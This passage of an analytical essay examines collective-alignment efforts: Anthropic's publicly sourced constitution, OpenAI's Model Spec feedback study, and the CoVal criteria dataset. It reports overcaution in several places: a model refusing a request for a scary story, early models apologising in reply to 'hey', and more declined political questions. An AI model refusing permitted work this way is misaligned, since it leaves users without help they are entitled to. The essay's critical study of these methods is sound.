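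*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because the smaller group can block a statement that the larger one supports unanimously. But the formula protects only the groups that the clustering finds. If a tenth of the larger group rejects a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.9 and passes easily. The researchers also chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy, so they wouldn't have noticed if a religious minority had been outvoted in both groups.

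Chance probably also affected some of the results. The surviving statements averaged at most about 139 votes each, perhaps 49 of them from the smaller group. If 85% of 49 people agree, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The median score was 0.70, very close to the cut-off, so several statements may have passed or failed by chance.

### From statements to principles

Three people then merged similar statements by hand. For example, "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" became part of a longer principle that also covered encouraging racism and discriminating by race or sexual preference. The researchers reworded each result as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

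Merging duplicates changes how much influence an idea has, because each principle counts as one vote in this kind of training and an idea that appears in three principles gets three votes. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates so that ideas wouldn't gain weight just because several people had submitted them without seeing one another's statements. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have represented majority opinion better, and says it isn't sure it made the right choice.

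The finished public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, and the two shared about half their ideas. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Its principles also more often described good behaviour to aim for, while Anthropic's tended to describe bad behaviour to avoid. Some principles would be hard to apply, such as choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

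### Training on the public constitution

In Constitutional AI, a language model, the grader, makes choices using these principles, and its choices replace human judgements about harm. A preference model learns from the grader's choices and from human comparisons of helpfulness. Huang and colleagues trained two small Claude models in the same way, except that one used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's, which they call the standard constitution.

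Keeping everything else the same made the comparison fair but limited the public's influence. Paid annotators still judged helpfulness, and the grader applied the public's principles to a set of prompts Anthropic had built for its own constitution. The company calls reusing those prompts "likely a mistake" because some of the new principles had little to do with them.

The developers also had to decide how much weight to give the harmlessness data. They reduced it after early versions of the models answered "hey" by apologising for previous harmful responses. Participants did not vote on this weight, although it affected how the models balanced caution against usefulness.

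| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Training on the public constitution did not measurably reduce the model's capability. The paper's abstract describes the public and standard models as equivalent on helpfulness and harmlessness, but its text reports that the standard model was more harmless by a barely significant margin. (One label in the paper reads "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the discussion treats a higher score as better.) The gap is 22 Elo points, which means people would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time, so the difference is small either way.

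The public model did better on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. Its bias score was lower on all nine social dimensions. The difference was particularly large for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic describes the overall difference as "clear but small".

On OpinionQA, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's principles about impartiality led the model to decline more political questions. If so, following the participants' principles made the model's answers less like public opinion, a possibility raised in the section on InstructGPT.

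The model could also apply a principle more broadly than its supporters probably intended. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the standard model wrote one. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", but the people who agreed with that principle may not have been thinking of requests for scary fiction. The researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences between the models, so this example doesn't show how often this happened.

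The researchers also did not measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow specific principles. The experiment is good evidence that changing the constitution changes the model, but much weaker evidence that the model does what the participants wanted.

### Ranking responses instead of writing rules

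OpenAI already had a rulebook for how its models should behave, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared it with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant judged between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranking four responses to each one and explaining the ranking. Three of the responses expressed different views about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. The participants didn't review the Spec itself. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. OpenAI calls this model the Model Spec Ranker.

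Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

An average agreement of 80% could describe very different situations. If every pair of responses split participants 80 to 20, a ranker that always sided with the majority would agree with people 80% of the time, and no ranker could do better. But a ranker would also score 80% if participants were unanimous on every pair and it contradicted them on one pair in five. The Spec would suit the group as well as any single set of rules could in the first case, but OpenAI would have good reason to change it in the second.

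The ranker may also have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Having the same model rank the responses without seeing the Spec would help show how much of the agreement came from the Spec and how much from that earlier training.

### What OpenAI adopted and set aside

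OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' judgements and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported the changes. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, including how much participants would value recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read everything if there were many more participants.

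The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary from a company that sells access to chatbots, gives these outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
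| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, pending more research and product work |

The adopted change clarified an existing rule, while the other two would have loosened restrictions. OpenAI says it was less likely to adopt a change if the relevant rule stood higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The refusal fits a broader commitment in the October 2025 Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) promises not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

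OpenAI acknowledges the study's limits. The sample was small and excluded people who couldn't read English, and the company's choice of prompts shaped the feedback. Participants judged each prompt in isolation, so they could favour erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. OpenAI focused on preferences that many participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

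### CoVal and the fourth root

A follow-up dataset, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), deals more directly with disagreement. It uses another part of the same study, in which participants rated six criteria for a good answer to each prompt, from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

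The full version of CoVal keeps all these criteria, even when they conflict. Each criterion that a response satisfies adds

mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

to its score, which the researchers then divide by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows very slowly. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one person writes and rates at 10 also contributes 10. If the researchers had added up all the ratings instead, the first would have counted eight times as much as the second.

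Suppose the five annotators in the car-ban example rate the criterion "take a clear position". The three who prefer a direct answer give it 6, and the other two give it −8. The mean is 0.4, so the criterion contributes only about 0.6 points. If one of the two also writes "give both sides equal space" and rates it 10, response B gains 10 points and easily beats A. The three could reverse this by each writing a criterion in favour of direct answers. The result would then depend on who writes criteria, which is the kind of influence that Huang and colleagues tried to remove by merging duplicates.

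Like pooled votes, a mean rating near zero can reflect either indifference or a sharp split. Hitzig and colleagues have released the individual criteria and ratings so that others can try different rules for combining them.

The core version keeps at most four criteria per prompt. A language model, with human review, rewrites the criteria in positive form and merges duplicates, then selects the highest-rated ones that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say the result often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

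One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion limits the answer to economic advantages, without moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Another requires Islamic context to explain why people accept the practice, and a third requires the drawbacks for women. The core version drops the religious context but includes "Mention how polygyny affects gender equality", so it decides part of the dispute against the people who wanted only the economics.

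Even the core criteria can be hard to reconcile. When a parent asked for help explaining "our beliefs on being gay" to a child, one core criterion was to avoid expressing personal opinions, and another was to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. That statement is a moral opinion, one that many people would agree with but some parents who ask this question won't share.

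### Testing the criteria on new responses

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the scores predict what people prefer. They recruited 982 people (685 from the original study and 297 new participants from 31 countries) and used 140 of the prompts. Each person ranked three responses: the original favourite, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

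Participants preferred the response with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This held for both versions of CoVal and for both new and returning participants. The scores predicted people's choices more reliably when the gap between them was larger. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one order per prompt, the full version put 75% of the pairs in the same order, and the core version 76%.

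The core version predicted the crowd's ranking of responses as well as the full one did, despite discarding most of the criteria. But the researchers built that ranking by averaging each response's position across participants (a Borda count). The test therefore compared one way of pooling people's views with another. A criterion that matters greatly to a small minority barely affects an average position, so the core version could drop it and lose almost no accuracy.

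Hitzig and colleagues don't recommend treating the scores as a general measure of quality. A model trained to maximise them might write long checklist-style answers that satisfy each criterion superficially. When people are deeply divided, the researchers suggest reporting results for different groups or under different weightings, not just one ranking.

### What consensus leaves out

Huang and colleagues found that participants mostly agreed with one another, and suggest that public participation could cut across partisan divides. They measured how divisive each statement was with

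polarisation = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|.

The median was 0.25, which would fit a statement that 85% of people accept and 10% reject. But people can agree that an AI should be fair and still disagree about which answers are fair. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour before they vote on a rule.

The consensus filter then removes much of the disagreement that does appear. For example, it dropped one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving out both keeps the constitution neutral between them, but the model will still get questions on which it has to favor one side. Which side it favors will depend on the rest of its training and on how the grader interprets other principles.

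The same thing would happen if the five annotators voted on rules about the car ban. All three people in one group would support "Take a position when asked" and neither person in the other would, so it would score 1 × 0 = 0. "Present both sides" would also score zero. Everyone would support "Write clearly", so it would score 1 and be the only one of the three rules in the constitution.

The filter can also miss an objection that everyone shares. It counts only agreement, so a statement that everyone rejects scores zero. The opposite rule can enter the constitution only if somebody proposes it.

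### Discretion when rules conflict

General rules often don't determine which response is better, which leaves annotators room for their own judgement. Buyl and colleagues call this room *alignment discretion* in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). They measured it in two datasets of human feedback, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and concluded that annotators had too much of it.

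*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes a method that sorts comparisons by what the principles imply. There is consensus if all the relevant principles favour the same response, conflict if at least two disagree, and indifference if none clearly applies. Conflict and indifference were common. Annotators also sometimes chose against a clear consensus, which the paper attributes to misreading or ignoring the principles. Either way, the rules a model learns can differ from the written ones.

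The public constitution leaves this kind of discretion in the car-ban example. One of its principles favours balanced information that reflects all sides, so B should beat A. Another favours clear and concise answers, which probably helps A. Both principles had wide support, but participants never voted on which should take priority. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, and say that these choices will need much more human input and care.

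OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that deals with some conflicts explicitly by giving each rule or instruction a level of authority. A safety rule overrides a user's request for help building a bomb, but a user who asks for a comic insult can override the default against abuse. For grey areas, the Model Spec lists considerations and gives examples of good and bad responses near the boundary. This guidance narrows the model's discretion, but OpenAI accepts that no mechanical rule can settle every case.

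Models may also fail to follow a clear rule. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed them 79% of the time on average, but did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Another copy of GPT-4.1 judged its responses, and newer models may do better. Still, political manipulation is close to the subject on which OpenAI overruled its participants, and keeping a strict rule there protects people only if the model follows it.

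### Who makes the final decision

The companies controlled much of both processes. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project chose the starting statements, the moderation criteria and the number of ideas to keep. OpenAI chose the prompts and the responses, and its staff decided which proposals to accept. In terms of Coyne's three roles for annotators, OpenAI's participants gave evidence about what people want but had no authority to bind the company. Anthropic's participants had more direct influence, since their votes selected the principles, but only over an experimental model.

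OpenAI's main defence is that its participants couldn't see all the consequences. Someone comparing two replies to one user has no reason to think about what happens when a chatbot writes millions of political messages, each aimed at a different person. This is a strong reason not to adopt every popular preference automatically, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to the company, which could have explained the risk and asked people again.

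Both companies also argue that written rules at least allow outsiders to object. In a policy memo, Anthropic says written rules let developers disclose the values behind a model in plain language, which is hard to do with thousands of separate comparisons. OpenAI argues that even very capable models will need public rules, because intelligence alone can't settle disagreements about values. Publishing the rules makes them easier to criticise, but doesn't give critics the power to change them.

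OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was still investing in collective alignment, and that public feedback had led to many changes in the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The CoVal validation study recruited new participants that year but asked them only to rank responses. Asking people about proposed rules would test public support more directly, and OpenAI says it would need to go back to participants to find out whether a proposal reflects what they want.
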